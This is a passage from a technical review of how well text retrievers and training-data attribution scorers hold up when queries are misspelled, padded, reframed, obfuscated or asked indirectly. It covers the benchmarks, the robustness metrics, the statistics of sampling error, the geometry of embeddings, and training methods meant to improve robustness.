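The search query most like an indirect question is the tip-of-the-tongue query, in which someone describes a film, book or other item they can't name. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) calls these queries verbose and especially difficult for existing systems. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that they average 156 words in one collection about books. It also describes their hedging, false memories and personal details, such as who else was in the room. Earlier collections cover films, music and video games, and *SciToT* (2026) adds scientific papers that a reader half remembers.

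*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo et al., 2026) generalizes the problem to "oblique" queries, where the property that makes a document relevant barely appears in the document's wording. One task asks for tweets that imply a certain stance towards a conflict. Another gives a vague recollection of an exchange in a congressional hearing, without the names or dates.

*OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores showing that current retrievers do very badly on both the tweets and the hearings. On the tweets, BM25 has an nDCG@10 of 0.0, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever 3.2 and Google's Gemini-2-Embedding 6.8. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which can search several times and reason between searches, reaches 14.1. On the hearings, Gemini-2-Embedding scores about 6 and the agent about 18.

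Abdalla and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the first search. They write that language models reliably recognize relevant documents when given them, but the retriever rarely returns these documents. "Reliably" may be too strong. When GPT-5.2 only had to pick relevant tweets from a supplied set of candidates, it scored 33.1, more than twice the agent's score but far from perfect. Incomplete relevance labels could account for some of the shortfall, since a more inclusive set of labels raises the score to 43.6.

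Questions that require reasoning pose a related difficulty because the document that helps may share few words with the question. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues compared clean scores on ordinary search tasks (the BEIR benchmark), reasoning-heavy questions such as forum posts and mathematical problems (BRIGHT), and long questions that require finding evidence in web pages (BrowseComp-Plus).

| Retriever | BEIR | BRIGHT | BrowseComp-Plus |
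|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contriever | 47.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| ReasonEmbed | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

ReasonEmbed's training clearly helps on the questions it was meant for, but the retriever scores 48.5 at finding duplicate questions on Quora, where BM25 scores 76.9. It is also sensitive to spelling errors, so it is a risky choice for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of prompt to expect.

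The hard benchmarks use different questions and documents from the easy ones, so these scores show that indirect questions are difficult, but not how much accuracy a given question loses when someone rephrases it indirectly. The nearest paired comparison is the ambiguity condition of Perçin and colleagues, which lowered performance on Natural Questions by 20% for BGE and 34% for BM25. Those rewrites were mild, for example "artist" in place of "rapper". The riddles in the planted-document experiment are much less direct, and they reduced the recall of question-and-answer MiniLM by 80%.

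### From search to attribution

The losses in these experiments should carry over most directly to scoring the question and answer together with a text retriever, provided that the scorer receives the prompt as the user typed it. The response can offset some of the damage from a misspelled name such as "Port Elory", though. If a model replies "Thomas Wren made the lens for the Port Ellory lighthouse", the reply supplies the correct spelling, and an answer-only scorer would not receive the misspelling at all. A reply of just "Thomas Wren" offsets less of the damage because it leaves out the place name.

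The order of harm partly matches the planted-document results. Politeness and on-topic padding, which leave the question mostly intact, usually harm dense retrievers less than heavy misspelling, which damages the words that identify the source. In the planted-document experiment, role-play and noise likewise harmed question-and-answer retrievers less than obfuscation did. Exceptions include Contriever's 40% loss on informal queries and BM25, which lost more to padding than to heavy misspelling on the biomedical questions.

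These search experiments include no equivalent of obfuscation, since a synonym changes a query's meaning far less than an unrelated word does. A single synonym caused losses of 22% to 27%, which suggests that replacing half the content words would severely harm retrieval, but nobody has measured this on a search benchmark with the retrievers that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested.

The corpora also differ in size. Natural Questions comes with about 2.7 million passages, while the FakeWiki benchmark began with 3,537 articles. With fewer documents to rank, a damaged query can still bring the right topic to the top. However, search collections do not deliberately include anti-documents, so a good search score does not show that a retriever can distinguish a source from an edited copy that lacks the answer.

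Two of the studies also had language models answer from memory, without documents, as they do in the attribution setting. This measures how a changed prompt affects the response, which search results cannot show. Perçin and colleagues found that typing errors considerably lowered the accuracy of answers from memory. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, Cao and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.8% from memory and 22.5% with retrieval, while informal wording made hardly any difference to answers from memory. An informal prompt may therefore leave the response unchanged and mislead only a scorer that reads the prompt, whereas a badly misspelled prompt is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

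## How robustness is measured, and how the measure changes the ranking

The experiments so far measure robustness as a loss in points, a loss in percent, or a lead over other scorers. On Li and colleagues' planted documents, the choice of measure changes which transformation ranks as the second most harmful and which scorer withstands it best.

### Points, percentages and leads

Let h be 1 if a correct source for question i is among the first k documents under condition t, and 0 otherwise. Condition 0 is the clean query. Over n questions, Recall@k is

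$$S_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{i,t}$$

The three usual comparisons are

$$\text{points lost} = S_0 - S_t$$

$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{S_0 - S_t}{S_0} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{gain over the best baseline} = S_t - \max_b B_{b,t}$$

where B is the score of baseline b under the same condition.

For example, ScoringModel's average Recall@10 falls from 77.2 on clean questions to 44.4 on obfuscated ones, a loss of 32.8 points and a drop rate of 42%. The best baseline scores 39.1 on obfuscated questions, so ScoringModel's gain is 5.3 points. The table gives the other results, calculated from the averages over the nine language models.

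| Measure | Role-played | Noise | Obfuscated | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rate, ScoringModel | 19% | 23% | 42% | 77% |
| Drop rate, SteerFuse | 28% | 32% | 56% | 79% |
| Drop rate, best baseline | 23% | 34% | 30% | 78% |
| Drop rate, MiniLM (QA) | 31% | 34% | 76% | 80% |
| ScoringModel's gain over the best baseline | 19.6 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| ScoringModel's gain over MiniLM (QA) | 25.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 | 7.1 |

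Indirect queries have the highest drop rate for every scorer. Obfuscation comes second for ScoringModel, SteerFuse and MiniLM, but noise comes second for the best baseline.

The ranking of two scorers can also depend on whether their losses are measured in points or as a percentage of the clean score. Under role-play, ScoringModel loses more points than the best baseline (14.7 against 12.8) but a smaller percentage. The same happens with indirect queries. Neither measure is meaningful without the clean score, because a scorer that never finds anything cannot score any lower.

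Unlike drops in points, drop rates don't change when the scores with and without obfuscation are scaled by the same factor, which is an advantage. Obfuscation lowers question-and-answer MiniLM's score by 26 points on the four language models where its scores look suspiciously low and by 53 points on the other five, but the drop rates are 74% and 77%. Whatever lowered the scores on those four models seems to have lowered them by about the same proportion with and without obfuscation.

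The disadvantage of drop rates is that they can become extreme when the clean score is low. Answer-only MiniLM finds the source for 18.4% of clean questions and 38.6% of obfuscated ones, a drop rate of −110%. Calculating a separate drop rate for each language model and averaging the nine gives −357%, mostly because clean recall on three of the models is below 8%. Some experimenters instead report the share of the clean score that remains, which *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) calls the retention ratio. This ratio can also pass its natural limit, which is 1. One retriever reached 1.04 after the experimenters inserted unrelated words into the queries.

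A scorer's gain over a baseline is a different measure from how much it loses when the wording changes. Li and colleagues emphasize that ScoringModel beats the best baseline by an average of 13.2 points on transformed queries. On clean questions it leads by 21.5 points. ScoringModel is the better scorer in both cases, but its lead shrinks when the wording changes, so the 13.2-point gain is not evidence that it loses less than the baseline.

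### A baseline that changes with the query

The best baseline on clean questions is a different retriever from the best baseline on obfuscated ones, so the 30% drop rate doesn't describe any single scorer that someone could use. Question-and-answer MiniLM drops by 76% when it is used for both sets of questions.

ScoringModel's gain over that fixed retriever is largest under obfuscation, at 31.5 points, but obfuscation is also where its gain over the best baseline is smallest. An auditor who has the prompt could often recognize obfuscation and switch retrievers, but would first need labelled test data to learn which one to use.

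A win count doesn't show how large each win was. ScoringModel won in 41 of 45 combinations of model and condition. Those wins include a lead of 43.4 points on clean questions with Llama-3.1-8B and a lead of 0.1 points on indirect questions with Llama-3.2-1B. In the second case, its score varied by 0.7 points between training runs, so the win could easily have been a loss. The 45 results also aren't independent, because they all come from the same test questions.

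The number of comparisons ScoringModel wins also depends on the competitors and the document cut-off. With SteerFuse included, ScoringModel ranks first outright in 37 of the 45 comparisons at a cut-off of ten documents. Li and colleagues count 66 wins out of 90 at cut-offs of one and five.

### The same average from different questions

The flip rate is the share of questions with a hit on the clean query that become misses on the transformed one. It distinguishes cases that have the same average recall. If recall falls from 80% to 60%, the scorer may have lost hits on 20% of all questions and gained none, a flip rate of 25%, or lost hits on 40% and gained them on 20%, a flip rate of 50%. The second scorer is much less predictable for someone with a single question.

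A stricter measure counts a question only if the scorer finds the source under every condition:

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_t h_{i,t}$$

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied measures of this kind to language models' answers in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They asked 13 models the same questions in several paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but results on individual questions changed far more often. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the majority result across the paraphrases was only 2.3 points less accurate than the result for the original wording, but the two differed on 21.8% of the questions.

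GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of the original questions correctly and 6.8% by majority, so correctness can have changed on at most 15.9% of them. The rest of those changes must be switches between a wrong answer and no attempt, which Faghih and colleagues grade separately.

Li and colleagues publish only averages for the planted documents, so the share of questions for which a scorer found the source under all five conditions is unknown. For ScoringModel, it is at most 17.7%, its average on indirect questions, and could be zero. It would be about 2% if hits under different conditions were independent, but they are probably correlated, since some articles are easier to find than others. Adding a condition can lower this worst-case measure but never raise it, so worst cases from experiments with different numbers of conditions are not comparable.

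### Comparing the two result lists

On a real corpus, an experimenter often doesn't know the correct source but can compare the list for the clean query with the list for the transformed one. The simplest measure is the share of documents the two lists have in common down to a given depth. If the clean query returns A, B, C and the transformed query returns B, A, D, the overlap is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 2/3 at depth three, and the average is 0.56.

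*An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes a weighted version, rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues proposed in 2010. In its usual form it is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

where the sets contain the first d documents of each list. The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives more weight to the top of the list. RBO is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A rank correlation such as Kendall's compares the order of every pair of documents instead, so over a whole corpus it mostly reflects the order of documents that nobody will read.

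These measures describe stability, not accuracy. Two lists may share nine of their ten documents, but only one may contain the correct source. A paraphrase may also replace the original article, which lowers the overlap but still counts as a hit on FakeWiki. A scorer that ignored the query and always returned the same ten documents would have perfect overlap. For influence attribution, it may even be correct for the list to change.

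*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), a study of a model that matches text with images, relates the change in the ranking to the change in the query:

$$\text{brittleness} = \log\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between original and changed query}}$$

Both distances are cosine distances between query vectors. The brittleness score is meant to distinguish disproportionate reactions from large changes in meaning. But the encoder being tested produces the vectors, so if it places a misspelled query far from the original, the denominator grows and the score falls, even though a person would consider the misspelling trivial.

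### Which cause each design isolates

The search experiments isolate the effect of the query text. Li and colleagues collected a new response to every transformed query. This is closer to what an auditor faces, but it mixes the effects of the prompt text, the wording of the response and missing answers.

An experimenter can also keep the response and change only the text that the scorer reads. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *reWordBench* with reward models, which score how good a response to a prompt is. They altered existing prompts and responses, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. A reward model with standard training preferred the better of two chat responses in 93.6% of cases before the changes and 78.3% after them. No model answered again, so the drop comes from the scorer. The nearest equivalent for attribution is the paraphrased condition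 of Hinterleitner and colleagues, where the gradient cosine almost always found the original example. With new responses, it fell to roughly chance.

A crossed experiment would separate the causes. The scorer would receive either the clean question or the transformed prompt, together with the model's response to either one. Here is an invented set of Recall@10 results:

| Text given to the scorer | Response to the clean question | Response to the transformed prompt |
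|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 70 | 60 |
| Transformed prompt | 40 | 50 |

Changing both the question text and the response lowers the score by 20 points, from 70 to 50. Changing only the question text lowers it by 30 points, and changing only the response lowers it by 10. The combined drop is smaller than the drop from changing the question text alone, which could happen if the new response restates the question in plain words. The auditor could recover 10 points by decoding the prompt and giving the scorer the clean question.

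Li and colleagues have the models' responses to both kinds of prompt, so they could complete this table for FakeWiki with new scoring but no new training or generation. The completed table would also show which question the question-and-answer retrievers received, since the published scores for transformed queries could belong to either row of the right-hand column.

The experiment should also record whether each response contains the reference answer. Dropping only the wrong responses to transformed prompts would leave the questions that the model answers most reliably, which may also be easier for the scorer. A fairer comparison would use the questions that the model answered correctly both times in all four cells, and report how many questions this excludes. An automatic exact-match search would reject "Wren" where the reference says "Thomas Wren", so a person should check a sample.

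New responses add another source of variation, because a model that samples its words may answer the same prompt differently. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by making the models always choose the most probable next word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, since this also changes the model's behavior and can shift its average score. Asking every clean question twice would show how much the ranking changes by chance, without changing the model's settings.

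### Does the new wording ask the same thing?

If a rewrite changes the question, a different ranking may be correct. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, makes the same point about its own design, in which a judge would seem unstable if it correctly gave different answers to two different questions.

Penha and colleagues checked their automatic rewrites and accepted between 35.5% and 62.8% of the paraphrases, depending on the generator and the dataset. One generator wrongly replaced "margin" with "border" in a question about active margins, a term from geology. Penha and colleagues accepted 99.5% to 100% of the rewrites that swapped neighboring letters, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. They accepted misspellings by rule, without judging them individually, and rejected paraphrases identical to the original query, which are useless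 for the test but keep the query's meaning.

How a study treats rejected rewrites also affects its results. Penha and colleagues replace each one with the original query, which pulls the average loss toward zero. Only 16 of the 43 web queries had an acceptable synonym from the WordNet dictionary. BM25 lost an average of 13 points over all 43, which means about 35 points per changed query if the other 27 were unchanged. It lost 20 points with letter swaps, which affected all 43. Per changed query, synonyms would therefore be more harmful than letter swaps. The 35-point estimate is shaky, because it is hard to reconcile with the average loss of only 8 points that Penha and colleagues report for paraphrases as a group. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem of unchanged queries by leaving out cases where a transformation doesn't apply.

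Automatic checks vary in strictness. Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new text for some of their changes. A sentence with one altered name could easily pass this test, much as an anti-document resembles its source. Faghih and colleagues had a language model judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same information, then used a second model to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. This filtering probably removes the more unusual rewrites, so Faghih and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the effect of real variation.

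Li and colleagues describe no such check for FakeWiki. The role-play and noise conditions hardly need one for each question, since they leave the question intact and a person could review the short list of frames once. *JudgeSense* similarly limits what needs checking by varying only a few fixed instructions. But a language model wrote each indirect and obfuscated query separately, so any of them may have changed the question's meaning. The validity of these two transformations, which are the most damaging for ScoringModel, is therefore the least certain.

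### How large is the change?

Changing one word alters a larger part of a short query than of a long one. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues point out that the same change can therefore be severe on one dataset and mild on another, since one word is about a sixth of an average MS MARCO query but less than a sixteenth of a HotpotQA question. Penha and colleagues suspect the same cause for their misspelling results, where the average loss was 25 points on the web queries and 8 on the open-ended questions, which are about twice as long. Part of that gap arises because the losses are measured in points and the clean scores differ. As drop rates, which measure loss relative to the clean score, they are about 44% and 30%.

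There is no common scale for comparing different transformations. Li and colleagues' obfuscation replaces at least half of the main content words, while their role-play frames add a short phrase. A milder obfuscation that replaced one word in ten might do less harm than a role-play prompt of several paragraphs. The FakeWiki results therefore rank only these templates at these strengths.

Testing each transformation at several strengths would make the comparison more informative. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* includes synonym replacement of one to three words per query. For obfuscation, an experimenter could replace 10%, 25% and 50% of the content words and plot recall against the share replaced. Indirectness is harder to grade, but annotators could count the identifying details, such as place or profession, that remain in each rewrite.

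### Sampling error

The FakeWiki test set has about 3,500 questions per condition. Miller gives the standard error of a score S from n independent yes-or-no results as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

For a score of 77.2% this is 0.7 points, which makes the 95% confidence interval about 1.4 points either side. But the questions come in groups of five about the same article, and a scorer that finds the article for one question is likely to find it for the others. Miller's correction adds the covariance between results in the same group. For groups of m questions with an average correlation ρ, it amounts to multiplying the standard error by

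$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.5. If all five questions always succeeded or failed together, the factor would be 2.2, because 3,500 questions would then give no more information than 700. The interval around 77.2% therefore extends between 1.4 and 3.1 points on either side, depending on the correlation within groups. Miller found factors from 1.1 to 3.05 on real language-model tests, with the largest on a reading test that has about 16 questions per passage.

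Li and colleagues report uncertainties for ScoringModel's scores that cover only the variation between training runs, all tested on the same questions. For clean questions on Llama-3.1-8B, the reported uncertainty is 0.2 points, but the sampling error from the choice of questions is alone at least 0.7 points.

Comparisons between conditions can be more precise than the separate scores suggest, because every question appears in both conditions. Suppose a scorer finds the source for 62.5% of role-played questions and 59.2% of padded ones. Treating these as separate samples gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference. If 10% of the questions succeed only under role-play and 6.7% only with padding, the paired calculation gives 0.7 points, before any correction for the grouping of questions by article. Drop rates are ratios, and the simplest way to estimate their uncertainty is to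 draw whole articles at random with replacement, recalculate the rate many times and measure the spread of the results.

Averaging over nine language models doesn't multiply the number of questions by nine, since every model answers the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a regression to extend Miller's approach to several models, with a separate level of difficulty for each group of questions. A similar regression could treat FakeWiki's articles as the groups.

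This matters for gaps of one or two points and for small test sets, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 60-point loss from indirect queries. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. Penha and colleagues' web results are based on 43 questions.

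## Why changed wording changes the ranking: geometry and query length

New wording can change a dense retriever's ranking only by moving the query's vector. The size of the move alone does not determine whether a wrong document ranks first. A simple inequality gives the condition for this to happen, but it relies on the idealization that a text's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of its parts.

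### The margin inequality

Let q be the vector of the plain question, n the vector of the added noise, and r the weight of the noise relative to the question. The padded query then has the vector

$$q' = q + r\,n$$

Cosine similarity divides every document's score by the length of q′. Dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so if the document vectors have length 1, only the dot products matter. Write d⁺ for the right document and d⁻ for a wrong one. The question's margin m for the right document and the noise's preference b for the wrong one are

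$$m = q\cdot d^+ - q\cdot d^-, \qquad b = n\cdot d^- - n\cdot d^+$$

The wrong document overtakes the right one when

$$r\,b > m$$

With a margin of 0.05 and a noise preference of 0.04, the order flips once r passes 1.25:

| Dot product with | Right document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Padded query, r = 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Padded query, r = 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

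Filler that is equally similar to two documents never changes their order, however much is added. A single wrong document moving above a correct one rarely changes Recall@10, because a hit becomes a miss only when ten wrong documents rank above every correct source.

The sum is almost exact for BM25, which adds up a score for each query word, so filler words count in full, as if r were 1. A dense retriever can learn to give filler less weight, which may be why on-topic padding hurt BM25's results so much more in the search experiments.

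The best test of such an inequality uses a different disturbance, rounding models' weights to fewer bits, which shifts every score slightly. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) reports this test. If no score moves by more than ε, the first result cannot be overtaken as long as it leads by at least 2ε, since the most it can lose is ε and the most a rival can gain is ε. The ratio of the lead to 2ε predicted how often the first result changed, with a rank correlation of −0.88 over 2,118 configurations. The correlation was −0.58 for the lead alone, and the size of the disturbance alone had almost no predictive value.

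The relation may be weaker at tenth place, the cutoff for Recall@10. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) reports that documents with a small lead over the eleventh result dropped out of the top ten more often, but that the relation was shallow. Rewording moves a query further than rounding does, and in less random directions, so neither result carries over directly to reworded queries.

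### How well real encoders fit the sum

Many encoders produce a text's vector by averaging its token vectors. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this to justify treating the text's vector as a weighted average of its sentence vectors. But each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, so adding filler changes the vectors of the original sentences.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) rebuilt document vectors as weighted sums of their sentence vectors. The best weighted sum explained 87.6% of the variance on average, a figure raised by fitting the weights to each document. For a vector of length 1, the unexplained part still has a length of about 0.35, much more than a margin of 0.05 between two documents' scores. If that part points in a random direction, it will usually have little effect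 on the difference between the scores, but this isn't guaranteed. The weighted sum therefore explains general tendencies better than it predicts the result for a single query.

Gao and colleagues also derived how much averaging dilutes each part. For k sentences with equal weights, the average cosine between the combined vector and its parts is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

where C is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the sentences. A question with three entirely unrelated filler sentences has C = 1, which gives 0.50. If the sentences share a topic and C is 0.3, the result is 0.88. This fits the milder losses from on-topic padding. When Gao and colleagues encoded groups of ten sentences with BGE-large, more varied groups did produce more diluted vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

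The weight r also depends on where the filler is placed. Lee and colleagues inserted placeholder text into documents, making up 20% of the total. For encoders that use absolute position numbers, the cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.885 when the placeholder text was at the beginning and 0.963 when it was at the end. If the placeholder text is unrelated to the document, these figures correspond to r of about 0.53 and 0.28. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) similarly found that the vectors of whole texts are closest to those of their opening segments. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is training on truncated texts, which lose their endings.

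The FakeWiki noise template puts all its filler before the question, so it probably gives the filler close to its maximum weight. But both position studies used documents, and short queries may behave differently.

### Role-play, substitution and indirect questions

A role-play frame also adds text, but usually only a few words, so r is small. It can still cause flips if it has a topic of its own. For example, "Field notes from a maritime historian" slightly favors articles about ships and historians.

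Substitution removes the original words' contribution to q and adds that of their replacements. Suppose the correct article outscores a wrong one by a margin of 0.05, of which "glassmaker" and "lighthouse" supply 0.04. Removing those words reduces the margin to 0.01. If their substitutes, "gardener" and "orchard", favor the wrong article by 0.02, the margin becomes −0.01 and the wrong article ranks first. A synonym works the same way, except that it usually keeps some of the original word's contribution.

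An indirect question shrinks the margin because it leaves out the identifying words. If only 0.01 remains, noise that favors the wrong candidate by 0.04 needs a weight of only 0.25 to flip the order. The riddle also adds text of its own, such as the keeper's evening routine, which increases the noise.

This matches the order of harm for ScoringModel and MiniLM on FakeWiki, but it doesn't prove that the account is correct, because margins and weights chosen afterwards could fit almost any order. Li and colleagues could test the account by measuring both quantities from their query and document vectors.

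### Large corpora and anti-documents

Each additional document is another chance for a flip. If every wrong document independently has a probability p of outranking the right one, the probability that at least one of N does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is one in a million, the failure rate is 0.35% for 3,537 documents and about 93% for the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions. If a rewording makes p ten times larger, the failure rate rises to only 3.5% for the smaller corpus, but failure becomes almost certain for the larger one.

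In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, Reimers and Gurevych (2020) used this formula and confirmed the tendency with unaltered queries. One of their dense retrievers clearly beat BM25 on 10,000 passages but fell slightly behind it on 8.8 million. When they mixed the correct passages with 100 million strings of random letters, dense retrieval ranked a random string above the correct passage for 7% to 10% of queries, while BM25 never did.

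Real documents are not independent, and many are too far from the query to matter. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged their text corpora by up to 58 times, the share of first results changed by rounding moved by less than three percentage points. That share depended on how many documents scored close to the top result. They argue that retrievers score many documents this closely because training separates a correct document only from the sampled negatives and does not push the first result away from the second.

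Anti-documents are designed to rank close to the top. An anti-document differs from its article mostly in lacking a fact, and a plain question doesn't contain that fact either. The two therefore score almost the same for that question, and even a light frame around it can swap their order. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compared documents with edited copies that support a negated claim. When the edits changed less than a quarter of the text, two dense retrievers ranked the original first in 48% to 55% of pairs, which is about chance. BM25 did so in 83% of the pairs with the smallest edits. Including a response that names Thomas Wren should help a dense retriever here, because the anti-document lacks that name.

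An auditor who doesn't know the right document can't calculate the true margin, but can calculate the gap between the first result and a later one. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports that the gap between the first and 25th results predicted successful retrieval better than the top score did, both on ordinary search tasks and on most sets of reasoning-heavy questions. The gap between the first two results is less useful when they are near-copies. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes that gap as noise and recommends removing duplicates first. FakeWiki contains many such pairs because it includes paraphrases and anti-documents.

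### Why long queries tolerate one changed word

Suppose a query has L equally weighted words, each favoring the right document by an average of a. Replacing one of them with a word that favors a wrong document by s flips the order when

$$s > (L-1)\,a$$

If a is 0.05 and s is 0.30, the ranking flips for a six-word query, because the other five words supply only 0.25. It doesn't flip for a 17-word query, where the other 16 words supply 0.80. MS MARCO queries average roughly six words and HotpotQA queries roughly 17, so the inequality is consistent with the suggestion by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues that length explains part of the difference in paraphrasing losses between the two datasets. Natural Questions falls between them in both length and loss. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing long and short queries within one dataset would be a better test.

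A longer query helps only if the extra words point to the target. Padding a question doesn't make its ranking more reliable, and neither does phrasing it as a long riddle.

Some words also affect retrieval more than others. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) put typing errors in different parts of MS MARCO queries and measured the Recall@50 of a BERT-based retriever. It fell from 73.5 to 46.5 with errors in random words, and to 34.2 with errors in words, typically names, that the query shares with the correct passage. Errors in words that were rare in the training data also did more harm. An invented name like Port Ellory is an extreme case because an off-the-shelf retriever has never trained on it.

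### What a misspelling does to the tokens

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits a word that isn't in its vocabulary into the longest pieces that are, starting from the left. One wrong letter can therefore replace the word's usual token with several unrelated ones, and the encoder then builds a vector from those. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e".

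Other errors leave most of a word's pieces unchanged. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas point out that "robustnessd" becomes "robust", "ness" and "d", which keeps the useful part intact. They also tried deleting misspelled words from the query. This worked well for unimportant words, but keeping the misspelling worked better for important ones, so the fragments must have retained some of the meaning.

An encoder that reads individual characters avoids the problem of unfamiliar pieces. On a medical language task, the model in *CharacterBERT* (2020) beat BERT by less than one point with correct spelling and by about five points with 40% of the test words misspelled. Retrievers built on large language models still split words into pieces, yet the general-purpose ones tolerate typing errors fairly well. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues suggest this is because their pretraining data included web text with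 many misspellings, though their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Evenly spread embeddings: a predictor but perhaps not a cause

Some encoders place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Others spread them more evenly over the available directions. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine over 100,000 random pairs of document vectors. They then correlated the average with the drop rates of seven retrievers:

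| Change | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word misspelled | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Retrievers with more concentrated vectors lost more performance when single words changed. When the whole question was paraphrased, this relation appeared only on HotpotQA. Seven retrievers is a very small sample, and these are the most striking of 36 correlations, but the single-word pattern recurs on all three datasets.

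To test whether similarity between document vectors affects robustness, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever with a penalty on that similarity. On FiQA, the average cosine similarity dropped from 0.801 to 0.139, and performance on clean queries stayed the same. Robustness did not consistently improve.

The margin inequality suggests why, since a large component shared by all the vectors cancels when you subtract one document's score from another's. Concentration makes the margin smaller, but it can shrink the noise preference by the same factor. Margins of 0.05 and 0.005 are equally safe if the noise preferences are 0.04 and 0.004, because both rankings flip at r = 1.25. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that three popular encoders perform comparably although their average distances between sentences range from about 0.2 to 0.8.

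The cancellation fails when some documents lie closer to the common direction than others. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), longer comments lay closer to it, and for BGE, closeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of length. Padding a query could then favor long documents regardless of their subject. Otherwise, something else in training, such as more varied data, may both spread an encoder's embeddings more evenly and make the encoder more robust.

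In many language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so swapping two words changes the representation of everything after the first swap. GTE, the steadiest retriever in the comparison, lets each token draw on the tokens on both sides. For their second intervention, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues converted the small Qwen3 retriever to this bidirectional attention and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, again without a consistent gain. They caution that the conversion may need much more training, so the result doesn't rule out attention as a factor.

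The evidence that larger Qwen3 retrievers are more stable is similarly tentative. Their advantage was clearest for misspellings, synonyms and missing function words, but only three sizes were compared. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, rounding changed fewer top results for a small encoder with wide margins than for a Qwen3 retriever with 12 times as many parameters.

### When the response lacks the fact

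All of this concerns how a scorer compares the texts it receives. If the model's answer to the riddle never names Thomas Wren, an answer-only scorer has no basis for ranking the original article above its anti-document, and wider margins or a larger encoder can't supply the name. A stable ranking could still be wrong because, as *PAGR* (2026) points out, an encoder with a systematic bias can be perfectly stable.

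## Training and fusion methods meant to make scorers robust

When the response contains the fact, training can make a scorer less sensitive to the wording around it, and a second scorer can correct some of its mistakes. An auditor can also try to restore the plain question before scoring. A gain from training is worth more if the scorer was tested on kinds of prompt changes it had not seen in training, because auditors rarely know what kind of prompt to expect.

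### Training on misspelled queries

In their 2022 experiment on typing errors, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tested ways to reduce the problem. One method, data augmentation, trains on either the original or a misspelled version of each question, chosen with equal probability, and keeps the same correct passage. Another adds an InfoNCE loss term with the misspelled question in place of the correct document. This term pulls a question's vector towards that of its misspelled version and away from the vectors of other questions. The table shows Recall@50 on MS MARCO.

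| Training | Clean | Errors in random words | Errors in words shared with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.5 | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Pulling the two versions together | 73.0 | 55.1 | 39.2 |
| Data augmentation | 72.7 | 61.7 | 49.1 |
| Both | 73.9 | 63.2 | 50.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from data augmentation, and performance on clean queries hardly changes. Together the two methods recover 62% of the loss from errors in random words, but only 42% of the loss from errors in the words that identify the passage.

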